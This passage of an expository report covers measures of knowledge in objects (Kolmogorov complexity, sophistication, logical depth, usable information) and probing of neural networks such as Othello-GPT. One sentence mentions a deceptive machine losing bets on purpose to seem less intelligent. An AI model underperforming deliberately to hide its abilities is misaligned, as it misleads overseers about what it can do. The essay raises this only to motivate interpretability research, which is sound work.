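In a 1965 passage quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could pick out particular computers "without explicit arbitrariness". But he expected the complexities given by "reasonable" ones to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would be good enough to talk about the complexity of *War and Peace*. This seems right in practice, and it would be good enough for the artifact too if the text is long, but not for short messages. A dot that marks a position on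 a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares provides only 20 bits, much less than a difference of a few hundred bits between computers.

### The search for a natural computer

A definition of "reasonable" would help. Müller noticed that the computer with the built-in string can imitate the ordinary one by putting a 1 in front of each program, while the ordinary one needs the whole million-bit string to do the reverse. Perhaps unnatural computers are hard to imitate.

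To test this, Müller studied a random walk through all the universal computers. Once a computer has read its first bit of input, it acts as another computer on the rest. Each step of the walk feeds in a random bit, avoiding any that would lead to a computer that isn't universal. If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each computer in the long run, those shares would measure naturalness without anyone having to choose a starting point.

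The walk doesn't settle into a stationary distribution. Müller constructs an endless series of universal computers in which the first leads to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. A walk that starts at the first computer follows the series forever with probability at least 0.288. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

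Some smaller sets of computers do give stable shares, but no single set is the natural one. Applying the same computable relabelling to every output of every computer in such a set produces a set that works just as well, and for many relabellings the new set differs from the original.

Müller thinks that any other attempt must fail for the same reason. To measure the complexity of a gas, for example, one has to turn its state into a string, which could list either the positions or the velocities first. Nothing in the theory of computation favours one order over the other. *Law without law* (2017) describes how people in the field instead choose an arbitrary universal machine and define everything with respect to it.

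The results about random walks are theorems, but the claim about every possible attempt is only an argument. It assumes that we can use only facts about which computers imitate which, and physics might supply others. A computer with the rock's key inside has to store a million extra bits, so it would presumably be harder to build. Someone whose standard parts included the key would disagree, because how hard a computer is to build depends on what parts are available. This is Goodman's problem again, with the key in place of "grue". But no one chooses which parts are common in the universe, so choosing a computer on that basis would make the measure relational and not observer-relative.

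### Noise, errors and short laws

Even if we all agree on a computer, Flint's remark that a random string can be as complex as a statement of the laws still applies, although Thompson's measure changes its form. If a million random digits were carved into a second stone in the artifact's script, that stone would save as much for those digits as the string's length allows, just as the artifact does for the textbook. A third stone could bear a textbook of the same complexity with every law wrong and do equally well for its own text, and even the plain rock holds a complete description of itself.

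Decoder length therefore measures how much of a given string we can get out of an object, not whether the string is about anything or is true. One sign of this is that algorithmic mutual information is symmetric, apart from a small logarithmic term. The textbook contains roughly as much information about the artifact as the artifact does about the textbook, but the textbook isn't about the artifact.

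One could add the missing condition by hand and consider only strings that state truths. That leaves a problem with the laws themselves, which may be short. An object can't save more bits than the string has, since

K(*x*) − K(*x*|*r*) ≤ K(*x*)

Suppose a complete statement of the laws takes 10,000 bits. With a 5,000-bit decoder, the artifact saves only 5,000 bits. If its script were a little harder to read and the decoder took 12,000 bits, the shortest program that outputs the laws would contain the laws themselves and not use the artifact. The artifact would then save nothing, like the rock, while a detailed photograph of a gravel path might save ten million bits of facts about gravel.

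That verdict is hard to accept, because finding the artifact could spare a civilisation centuries of experiments. A short program that prints the laws exists whether or not anyone finds the artifact, but somebody who doesn't know physics can't pick it out from the 2^10,000 strings of the same length. Including the finder's background knowledge in the input to both programs doesn't change the verdict, because even for a finder who knows no physics, the shortest program that prints the laws is at most 10,000 bits long.

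Consequences of the laws that a program can compute add almost nothing to the artifact's complexity, however much text they fill. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of the binary digits of π. A fixed program prints as many as one asks for, so the first billion can be described by that program plus about 41 bits to specify the number. Popper's never-read tables of logarithms fill volumes, but a short program could print them all, so they too have very little complexity. The million incompressible bits in the first example must therefore have come mostly from things the laws don't determine, such as measured quantities, historical accidents and the author's choice of words.

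### Structure and noise

Several people have tried to count only the part of a string's complexity that reflects structure. Kolmogorov proposed a way of doing this in a talk in Tallinn in 1974, as *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) recounts. The idea is to describe a string *x* in two steps, first describing a set S that contains it and then saying which member of S it is. His structure function is

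h_*x*(α) = the smallest value of log₂|S| among sets S that contain *x* and have K(S) ≤ α

Here |S| is the number of members of S, so log₂|S| is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out *x* from S. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) illustrates this with a picture of rain. If there are only enough bits to say that it is a picture of rain, the receiver can fill in the drops at random.

Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, turns this into a single number. A two-part description of *x* consists of a model and whatever else is needed to get from the model to *x*. As Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans explain in *The problem of Sophistication*, the sophistication of *x* is the size of the smallest model among the two-part descriptions whose total length is within some fixed allowance of K(*x*). A television test pattern has low sophistication because all of it is simple. White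 noise also has low sophistication, because "a random pattern of this size" is a good model of it. A film should have higher sophistication than either. Effective complexity, a variant introduced by the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, is the length of a concise description of an object's regularities.

This measure fails to tell the laws from a random string, which is what Flint needed. Compressing a statement of the laws until no shorter program produces it gives an incompressible string, and the best model of any such string is just "a string of this length". The laws in their most compact form therefore have as little sophistication as coin tosses. The structure they describe is in the world, and it would show up in a long record of observations, say of the planets. The laws would be part of the model of that record, and the errors of measurement would be outside it. Whether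 the artifact contains that model is a better question than whether its inscription looks structured. But the model is as short as before, so the objection about short laws still applies.

Sophistication also depends on the choice of computer, and much more seriously than K(*x*) does. Changing the computer may alter the length of each model by only a constant, but the allowance is a constant too, so the change can push descriptions in or out of consideration and make the answer jump by any amount. Bloem and colleagues describe what happens at both extremes:

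- On some computers, the winning model is always a universal computer. It has a fixed size and can produce anything, so every string has the same small sophistication. People usually respond by banning universal computers as models. One can get round the ban with a computer that gives up after an absurdly long time, which behaves like a universal one for any string we are likely to meet.
- On others, the only descriptions within the allowance are those whose model contains the entire string. Sophistication is then equal to K(*x*), apart from a constant, and white noise counts as pure structure.

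The size of the allowance also matters, and *m-sophistication* (2010) describes sophistication as unstable when that size changes. In *Two Problems for Sophistication*, Bloem and colleagues suggest that sophistication may be impossible to quantify objectively, though they admit in their slides that their arguments are informal and that they would be happy to be proved wrong.

Another approach is to blur the details first. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* simulates cream mixing into coffee and considers the Kolmogorov complexity of a coarse-grained picture of the cup. Blurring our stones in the same way would remove the traces left by stray photons and keep the artifact's letters. But somebody has to decide how much to blur, and a rock with enough craters would still look complicated.

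Sophistication is hard to use even when the computer and the allowance are fixed. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), mathematicians can prove that highly sophisticated strings exist but can't point to a particular one. Another difficulty, according to the paper, is that the definition allows unlimited computing, so many objects that seem complex turn out not to be. Popper's tables are like this, since they are simple only for someone with the time to calculate them.

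## The computing work left to the reader

A short program could print all of Popper's never-read tables, so they save a reader almost nothing in program length, but they do save the reader the computation of running it. Flint came to think that a definition of knowledge must take this kind of saving into account. Suppose one machine only records its surroundings, like the camera that records everything, while another makes the same recordings and also builds a model from them. Most people would more readily say that the second machine has knowledge. Building the model involves only computation and almost always loses information, so a definition that ignores computation must count both machines as having knowledge or neither. Flint considers both answers wrong.

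If a clerk could extract the model in an afternoon, it is plausible that the recorder has the same knowledge in a less convenient form. This is much less plausible if the extraction would take billions of years.

### The textbook and the laboratory

A commenter on Flint's posts suggested counting the yes/no questions about a subject that an observer who starts with no knowledge of it could answer by examining a region, with a limit on the effort allowed. Flint liked the limit and illustrated it with four sources of chemistry:

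- a textbook
- the journal papers from which one could, in principle, work out everything in the textbook
- the raw experimental data from which one could work out the papers
- the apparatus and materials with which one could collect the data.

Flint thinks that one could answer more questions with each successive source, but only with more effort. Whether the laboratory holds more chemistry than the textbook depends on how much effort is allowed. A student with a weekend will learn more from the textbook, while a research institute with fifty years may learn more from the laboratory. With no limit on effort, someone could learn a lot of chemistry even from an ordinary rock by studying the reactions in it. Another commenter thought the effort required was the main difference between a rock and a chemistry textbook, and described knowledge as a sort of crystallized computation.

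Flint noticed a drawback to counting questions. Anyone with the apparatus can easily answer any number of questions about the distance between two flasks, but someone with a goal is more likely to want to know which reactions produce a certain molecule. Flint also asked the commenter how to define effort.

### A number and its factor

Suppose someone multiplies two large primes, *p* and *q*, and publishes the product N = *pq*. If *p* is the smaller prime, N determines it completely, so

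H(*p*|N) = 0

where H(*p*|N) is the uncertainty about *p* that remains once N is known. The Kolmogorov complexity of *p* given N is also small, since one fixed program can factor any number. By either measure, a slip of paper bearing *p* tells the owner of N almost nothing new. But it is worth a great deal to someone who needs the factors, because a single division now gives *q*.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) compares how many steps multiplication and factoring take. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps. The fastest method he knew for factoring an *n*-digit number on an ordinary computer takes roughly 2^(*n*^(1/3)) steps, an estimate that depends on unproved conjectures. In February 2020, Fabrice Boudot and colleagues announced the factors of RSA-250, a 250-digit product of two large primes that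 RSA Laboratories had published as a challenge. It was then the largest of the challenge numbers that anyone had factored. A slip of paper with one of its primes on it would have been valuable before the announcement but is worthless now that the factors are public, although neither the number nor the slip has changed.

Mathematicians distinguish between specifying a number and knowing it. Aaronson notes that the largest known prime in 2011 was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that" specifies a larger prime, but nobody would call it a known prime. He suggests this is because we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number, but no method we can prove is fast for the second.

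### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring a message's value by the work it spares its receiver. His example, which *Algorithmic statistics* quotes, is a table giving the positions of the moon and planets every day for a hundred years. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but its owner doesn't have to redo the calculation. Bennett says a message's value lies in its "buried redundancy", the parts that a receiver could have predicted, but only with difficulty.

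His measure, logical depth, is the shortest time in which a computer could produce a string *x* without using a program that is itself suspiciously compressible:

D_*s*(*x*) = min { T(*p*) : U(*p*) = *x* and |*p*| − K(*p*) < *s* }

Here *p* is a program, |*p*| is its length, T(*p*) is its running time on the universal computer U, and *s* is the maximum number of bits by which *p* may be compressible. Without this limit on compressibility, every string would be shallow, because a program can always contain the string and print it. If the string has a hidden pattern, the printing program is compressible and the limit excludes it.

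A row of zeros is shallow because a short loop produces it quickly. A series of coin tosses is shallow too, because the best program for it just prints it. The second million digits of π may be deep, because the short programs that produce them seem to be slow, though Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, says this is unproven. He counts a fossil as deep because it is plausible only as the result of a long evolution. An old rock is usually not deep, even if its isotopes record its age, because a computer could simulate the ageing quickly.

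Depth distinguishes an artifact from an ordinary rock without reference to a text, a reader or a goal, but for the wrong reason. Bennett found the pull-tab of a beer can outside his hotel and judged it nearly as deep as the civilization that made the beer. The pull-tab has a long history but contains no statements. A physics textbook with every law wrong could also be as deep as a correct one. And like sophistication, depth doesn't distinguish the most compact statement of the laws from coin tosses.

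The slip bearing *p* is shallow too, since *p* on its own looks random. We have to take account of what its reader already has. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, studies how depth changes when the computer receives auxiliary information. If that information is N, then printing *p* is no longer allowed for small *s*, because a short factoring program could replace the printed digits. The depth of *p* relative to N is then roughly the time it takes to factor N, which is the work that the slip saves. (Bédard's own theorems use a time scale so coarse that factoring would count as instantaneous, so they don't help with this case.)

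Depth also depends on *s*. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) constructs a series of strings for which allowing one more bit of compressibility can reduce the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function.

### Adding length and time

Kolmogorov acknowledged in his first paper on complexity that his measure left out the effort of turning a program into its output. One remedy is to set a time limit and consider only programs that finish within it. As *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains, Leonid Levin's measure instead takes length and running time into account together. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper first published in 1984, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. With logarithms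 to base 2, this is

Kt(*x*|*y*) = min { |*p*| + log₂ *t* : *p* produces *x* from *y* in *t* steps }

Doubling the running time therefore raises Kt by as much as making the program one bit longer. This weighting is natural because someone who is missing *k* bits of a program can try all 2^*k* possibilities. Levin shows that for problems whose solutions are quick to check, trying candidates in order of increasing Kt is as fast as any other method, up to a constant factor. Factoring is such a problem, since one division checks a candidate.

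Kt therefore relates bits to search time. An object that lowers Kt by 40 bits makes a blind search about a trillion times shorter. By this measure, the 5,000 bits that the artifact saves on a short statement of the laws seem much less trivial, although physicists don't look for laws by trying every possible string.

However, Kt is too lenient as a measure of what a reader can get out of an object. Suppose Flint's rock in orbit has a million bits of human affairs in its altered atoms, and a 50,000-bit program could recover them in 2^200 steps, or about 10^60, far more than any real computer could perform. The running time adds only 200 bits, so the rock still saves almost 950,000. A strict time limit gives a better result, though somebody has to choose it. If the reader has 10^20 steps, the program doesn't finish and the rock saves nothing.

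### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the reader and not just the time. They start with a class V of predictors. Each predictor *f* examines a value *x* and assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the value that turns out to be correct. Then

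H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average penalty that predictors in V can achieve after seeing X

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

where ∅ means that the predictor sees nothing. The usable information I_V is how much X helps the best predictors in the class. If V contains every possible function, it equals mutual information.

Suppose A and B are independent fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and Y is A XOR B. Each reader in V can look at only one digit. Given either digit alone, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so these readers learn nothing about Y from the pair. If a machine replaces A with A XOR B, a reader who looks at the new digit knows Y.

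| What the reader has | Mutual information with Y | Usable information about Y |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A XOR B and B | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Processing can't increase mutual information, because any predictor that uses the processed data can be turned into one that takes the raw data and processes it first. If all functions are allowed, this combined predictor was already available. A limited class may not contain it, so processing can supply a step that no reader in the class could perform. Flint's argument requires this. Levin proves that processing can't increase algorithmic mutual information either, and comments, "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" Unlike the uninformed witness, a year of video contains the information, but a reader may be unable to use it until it has been processed.

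Xu and colleagues apply their measure to encrypted text. A reader with unlimited computing power and the public key could work out the message, so the encrypted text has as much mutual information with any topic as the plain text does. Readers who understand ordinary language but can't break the cipher get almost no usable information from it until someone decrypts it. The same holds for the encrypted disc. Unlike mutual information, usable information also depends on direction, because multiplying two primes is easy but recovering them from their product is hard.

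*From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games without studying any human games. The rules of the games and the learning method are both short, so by the older measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization" of Shannon information. In this report's terms it is relational, because nobody's attitude affects the result once V and the probabilities are fixed. The choice of V still matters a great deal, since a representation can contain plenty of information in a form that a given predictor can't use, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out. The same problem affects probes, the small decoders that people train on neural networks.

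The laws of physics cause the same problem as before. Xu and colleagues require that if a reader in V can make a forecast after seeing X, V also contains a reader who makes the same forecast without seeing X. So if a reader in V can state the laws after studying the artifact, another reader in V can state them without it, and the artifact provides no usable information about them.

One way round this is to treat the object as a processing step. Let Q be a number chosen at random and Y its logarithm, and let the readers be people who can copy figures but can't calculate. They get little usable information about Y from Q alone, but a table *t* turns Q into an entry that they can copy. The table's contribution is then

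I_V(*t*(Q)→Y) − I_V(Q→Y)

By this measure, Popper's tables contain knowledge even though the logarithms never vary. Truth also matters, because a table of wrong figures would not help readers who take its entries at face value. An artifact that answers questions in physics could be said to contain knowledge in the same way, once somebody specified the questions.

### Whether the rock does any of the work

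Aaronson answers Putnam and Searle by considering how much computation the interpretation requires. In his version of their argument, someone labels the starting and final states of a waterfall so that the flow of water matches the moves of a chess program. Aaronson replies that anyone using the waterfall to play chess would need an efficient way to encode a position as a starting state, and another to read a good move from the final state. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and uses similar amounts of time and memory. If he is right, the waterfall contributes nothing to the computation, regardless of who interprets it.

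The conjecture assumes a reasonable way of writing down the waterfall's states, since a contrived one could include the chess moves. Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare two tasks by translating one into the other, because a powerful enough translator could ignore the second task and solve the first by itself. They therefore allow only translators too weak to do this, such as ones with very little memory. Aaronson thinks philosophers should adopt the same rule.

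Stored text is a harder case because reading it may take hardly any computing. The million-bit XOR key converts the rock's bits into a physics textbook with one simple operation per bit, so the rock would pass even under a strict time limit. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) discusses a similar trick, a program consisting of a huge table of answers. The program runs quickly because its code already contains the results.

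Aaronson's idea still works if we compare the decoder's length as well as its speed, since an object may contribute by saving either length or time. The rock saves neither, because if we remove it, we can replace the key with the textbook itself without making the program longer or slower. Without the artifact, the program needs almost a million more bits. Without the slip bearing *p*, the program can stay short but has to spend time factoring N.

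Short laws remain a problem, because a program that prints them may be both shorter and faster than the artifact's decoder. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the remark, made about another problem, that an efficient program might exist even though finding it would take exponential resources. Likewise, the program that prints the laws may be hard to find, and the artifact saves the reader that work. How much work it saves depends on what the reader already knows.

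Aaronson's reply also leaves open which interpretation is correct. Davidmanheim argued online, in *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, that the computing happens wherever someone constructs the mapping. A commenter objected that this rules out some interpretations without solving the general problem of interpreting computation objectively. Davidmanheim answered that one needn't define fire to point out something that isn't on fire. That seems a fair defence of the claim that the rock isn't doing the computing, but someone looking for a definition of knowledge still needs to solve the general problem.

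### Agreement up to a polynomial

The computing effort a task takes depends on the type of machine. Using Peter Shor's algorithm, a large enough quantum computer could factor N in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of digits, so the slip would be of little use to the computer's owner. The laws of physics determine which machines are possible, so effort isn't a matter of opinion, but it still depends on which machines a finder owns.

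How much computing is left to the reader also depends on what the reader already knows. Bennett describes XORing a deep string *x* with a random string *r* to get *y*. Both *r* and *y* are shallow, but the pair is deep because anyone who has both can quickly recover *x*. A sheet bearing *y* is therefore as useful as *x* to a reader who already has *r*, but is noise to anyone else.

The choice of questions matters too. Aaronson takes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but can't quickly give the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson suggests describing knowledge as the ability to answer an infinite family of questions quickly. But he notes that a question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to a hard family of questions about large numbers in general and to a very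 easy one about large numbers ending in 0.

Computer scientists still agree on a great deal. Whether a task takes polynomial or exponential time doesn't depend on how many memory tapes the machine has, and it rarely depends on the encoding. Aaronson accepts that it can depend on whether the machine is a quantum computer, and considers this a strength. One could argue that no objectivity beyond this agreement is needed.

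Measuring the computing work left to the reader is enough for some comparisons, such as between a plain text and an encrypted one whose reader lacks the key, assuming the cipher is hard to break. But Bennett admits that depth is less machine-independent than Kolmogorov complexity, because of what he calls "polynomial slop". One machine might need *t*² + 4*t* + 23 steps for what another does in *t*. At 10^10 steps a second, a job that takes one machine a second could take the other about 300 years. A measure that varies this much between machines can't reliably rank the chemistry textbook above the journal papers.

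A more basic problem with applying the distinction to a single object is that the distinction concerns how effort grows as a task gets larger, and an artifact has only one size. Aaronson raises this objection for chess. Perfect play on an ordinary board might take about 10^60 steps, which is a fixed number and so trivially polynomial. Similarly, for any one N there is a fast program with *p* built in. We can exclude that program by counting its length or by asking about many different numbers, but the number on the slip doesn't determine which we should do.

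In the discussion after Bennett's talk, Gell-Mann said that anyone interested in short messages should specify the describing system and its language from the beginning. The physicist Wojciech Zurek was more hopeful, arguing that observers who can easily communicate will also agree on which ways of grouping physical states are simple. That would give people on Earth a shared standard for judging how much work an inscription leaves to its reader. But the makers of an alien artifact might not share that standard, since they have never communicated with the people who found it.

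## Decoders tested on neural networks

Nobody has an alien artifact to test these criteria on, but people who study artificial neural networks have a similar problem. A network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer calculates a list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and each number is the activity of one artificial neuron. Engineers choose the number of layers, but an automatic training procedure adjusts the constants in the calculations, so nobody decides what the numbers in the lists should stand for.

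Researchers can record and change every number in a neural network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this with unlimited access to a living brain, which many philosophers and scientists think would still leave us far from understanding thought. If content is a physical fact about a network, researchers with all the physical facts should be able to find it, whereas if it depends on the choice of decoder, what they find should change with the decoder.

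Flint's question came from the same need to find out what a machine knows without relying on its reports. Flint didn't trust bets either, since a deceptive machine might lose money on purpose to seem less intelligent. Flint also admitted that reading the machine's internals directly might be impossible.

### What the probe learns by itself

A probe is a small model trained to detect a property from a network's activity. To find out whether the activity shows which words are nouns, researchers run the network on sentences with known parts of speech, record its activity for each word, and train the probe to predict the part of speech from that activity. They then test the probe on other sentences. A linear probe scores each possible answer by multiplying each neuron's activity by a fixed weight and adding up the results, then picks the answer with the highest score. A nonlinear probe has at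 least one extra layer, so it can combine the activities in more complicated ways.

A probe is a decoder, and an accurate one may have learned the parts of speech itself. The activity usually reveals which word went into the network, so a powerful enough probe could memorise a dictionary. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this danger by giving every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random. A word kept its label wherever it appeared. The network's training had nothing to do with these labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them. They tested probes on ELMo, an early language network:

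| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one extra layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on nonsense labels its selectivity. The linear and nonlinear probes are almost equally good at parts of speech, but the nonlinear one would have done nearly as well with nonsense labels. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher only because it made individual words easier to recognise.

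Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between reading a property and learning it. Let S be a sentence, T the parts of speech of its words, and R the activity that the sentence produces in BERT, another language network. They assume that different sentences always produce different activity, so that one could in principle recover S from R. Processing can't increase mutual information, so

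I(T;S) ≥ I(T;R) ≥ I(T;S)

The network calculates its activity R from the sentence S, so R cannot contain more information about grammar than S does. It cannot contain less either, because one could calculate S from R. The network's activity therefore contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence. If probing means estimating mutual information, we know the answer in advance, and the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex it is.

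This argument is valid, but it seems to count against using mutual information here, and the paper's experiments suggest why. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with a simpler system that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activity can't contain less information about parts of speech than those lists do, because the word can be recovered from that activity. Yet their estimates for BERT were lower in six of the eleven languages. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning a good probe from limited data. They concluded that researchers should rigorously define "ease of extraction", which is close to what usable information measures.

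They also objected that the best probe for random labels is one that only memorises, and that memorising words is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang's control randomises the labels, while Pimentel and colleagues' control replaces the network's activity with something simpler. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two controls are equivalent if both are random.

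Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents high selectivity as a sign that the network really encodes the property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to networks that reason in steps. Its probes predict whether a state from the middle of the reasoning will lead to success. States from earlier positions lead to success more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among them. Such controls are useful, but each detects only a shortcut that researchers anticipated.

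### An Othello board in two frames

The best-known case of choosing the wrong frame involves Othello, a board game in which two players put black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The network only had to predict a legal next move, and nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training, compared with 93.29% before. A second network, trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, predicted illegal moves 0.02% of the time, so memorising games can't explain the result.

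Li and colleagues then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

An untrained network's activity also preserves some information about the moves. If the nonlinear probe had been computing the board from that information, it should have done well on both networks. Training therefore seemed to have produced a representation of the board, though not one that a linear probe could decode.

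Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same trained network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6% in the best layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported 99.5%. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy by an unsupervised method.

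The network predicts moves for both players, so whether a black disc counts as "mine" changes every turn. Suppose that a weighted sum of the activity at one square is positive for "mine" and negative for "yours":

| Player to move | Disc | In the new frame | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | Positive |
| Black | White | Yours | Negative |
| White | Black | Yours | Negative |
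| White | White | Mine | Positive |

Black discs give a positive sum on half the turns and a negative one on the other half, and so do white discs. Adding a number that shows whose turn it is doesn't help a linear probe, because the colour depends on the XOR of the turn and the sign, and no weighted sum can calculate an XOR. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda speculates that the earlier nonlinear probe had learned to calculate this XOR. Nanda reports that the researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was calculating something from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original study, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

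The change of frame affected how much calculation the probe had to do, but not the network, its activity or its moves. It also didn't affect what a person could learn about the board, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black" or "white".

"Black" and "mine" are related much like Goodman's "green" and "grue". Defining "mine" and "yours" from "black" and "white" requires mentioning whose turn it is, and so does the reverse. Goodman's example gave no neutral reason to prefer one pair of terms, but in this network, "mine" and "yours" are much easier to read with a linear probe. Anyone who trains linear probes for both pairs will find this, whichever pair they learned first. But the result depends on using linear probes. If the standard probe had the XOR with the turn built in, "black" and "white" would be easier to read. The difference is therefore objective, but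 it is a relation between the network, the pair of terms and a class of decoders.

### Changing the state and checking the output

Even an accurate probe might be reading something that the network doesn't use, just as a computer doesn't use the traces that light leaves on its case. Researchers can test for this by changing the network's activity and watching the output. Li and colleagues adjusted the activity until the probe read one disc in an Othello game as the other colour. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. If the network was using the representation the probe had found, its predictions should fit the altered board rather than the real one.

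The adjusted network's moves did fit the altered board. Nanda and colleagues report the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves the network includes and legal ones it leaves out. Judged by the altered board, an unadjusted network makes 2.72 errors, and the original method of adjustment reduces this to 0.12. With the new frame, they got the same effect by adding a fixed list of numbers for "mine" or "yours" to the network's activity, which left 0.10 errors. Adding the numbers for "empty" erased a disc and reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. The original method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

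These tests come much closer to establishing content than a correlation does. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property during a task: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Mutual information covers only the first condition. The altered Othello network meets all three, because its state misrepresents the game it has been given and the network chooses moves that would be right if the state were correct.

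Nanda and colleagues also found, however, that from about the middle of the game onwards the network had often settled on the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly. When they changed the board represented inside the network in these late positions, its moves still changed as expected, with only 0.112 errors on average. They suggest that the network has more than one way of finding moves and that some of these may not need the full board.

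Misrepresentation is also harder to define than the Othello case suggests. Suppose a network classifies pairs of objects as the same or different, but is always wrong about one particular pair. We could say that it misrepresents that pair, or that it correctly represents a slightly different property, "the same, or that pair". The second description fits its behaviour perfectly. Geiger and colleagues consider two reasons to prefer the first description anyway: sameness is simpler, and a larger system containing the network might tend to correct the wrong answer. The first reason again depends on description length. The second depends on what the larger system does with the answer, which is also a physical fact, though not one about the network alone.

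### A theorem for networks

Researchers have extended these tests from single properties to whole algorithms. Suppose a network is shown two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and compares the two results. To test whether the network works this way, researchers run it on one input but replace the part of its activity that supposedly holds the left result with the corresponding part from another input. If the network's output changes just as the algorithm's would after the same swap, the network passes.

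To find the part to replace, we need an alignment map, which converts a layer's activity into new coordinates, one or more of which stand for the left answer. We replace those coordinates, convert everything back, and let the network continue. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work in which no group of neurons in a trained network matched the steps of this algorithm, but rotating a layer's coordinates was enough to reveal them. A rotation is a linear map, and most researchers use only linear maps, although the definition also allows nonlinear ones.

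Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They make five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs one after another, as one can with sentences.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some state would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
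- The network performs the task correctly.

They prove that under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task matches the network under some alignment map. The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Because each input produces different activity, the activity at a layer determines the input, and therefore the algorithm's answer at that step. The map puts this answer in a separate coordinate and keeps the remaining information in the others. When a researcher replaces the answer, the map converts the result into a state from which the remaining layers produce the output that the algorithm would give with the new answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

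Putnam labelled a rock's states after working out what the automaton would do, and this map uses the algorithm's answers similarly. The new theorem is stronger in one respect, because the map works for every input and for every replacement taken from another input, whereas Putnam's labels fitted a single history. The theorem therefore meets a version of the demand that an interpretation cover what would have happened in other circumstances. Chalmers could still object that the algorithm's variables don't occupy separate regions of the network, since they are separate only in coordinates that the map created. Geiger and colleagues call the result an "even stronger triviality argument". It most resembles Putnam's claim about automata with inputs and outputs, and it doesn't apply to an ordinary rock because a rock doesn't perform the task.

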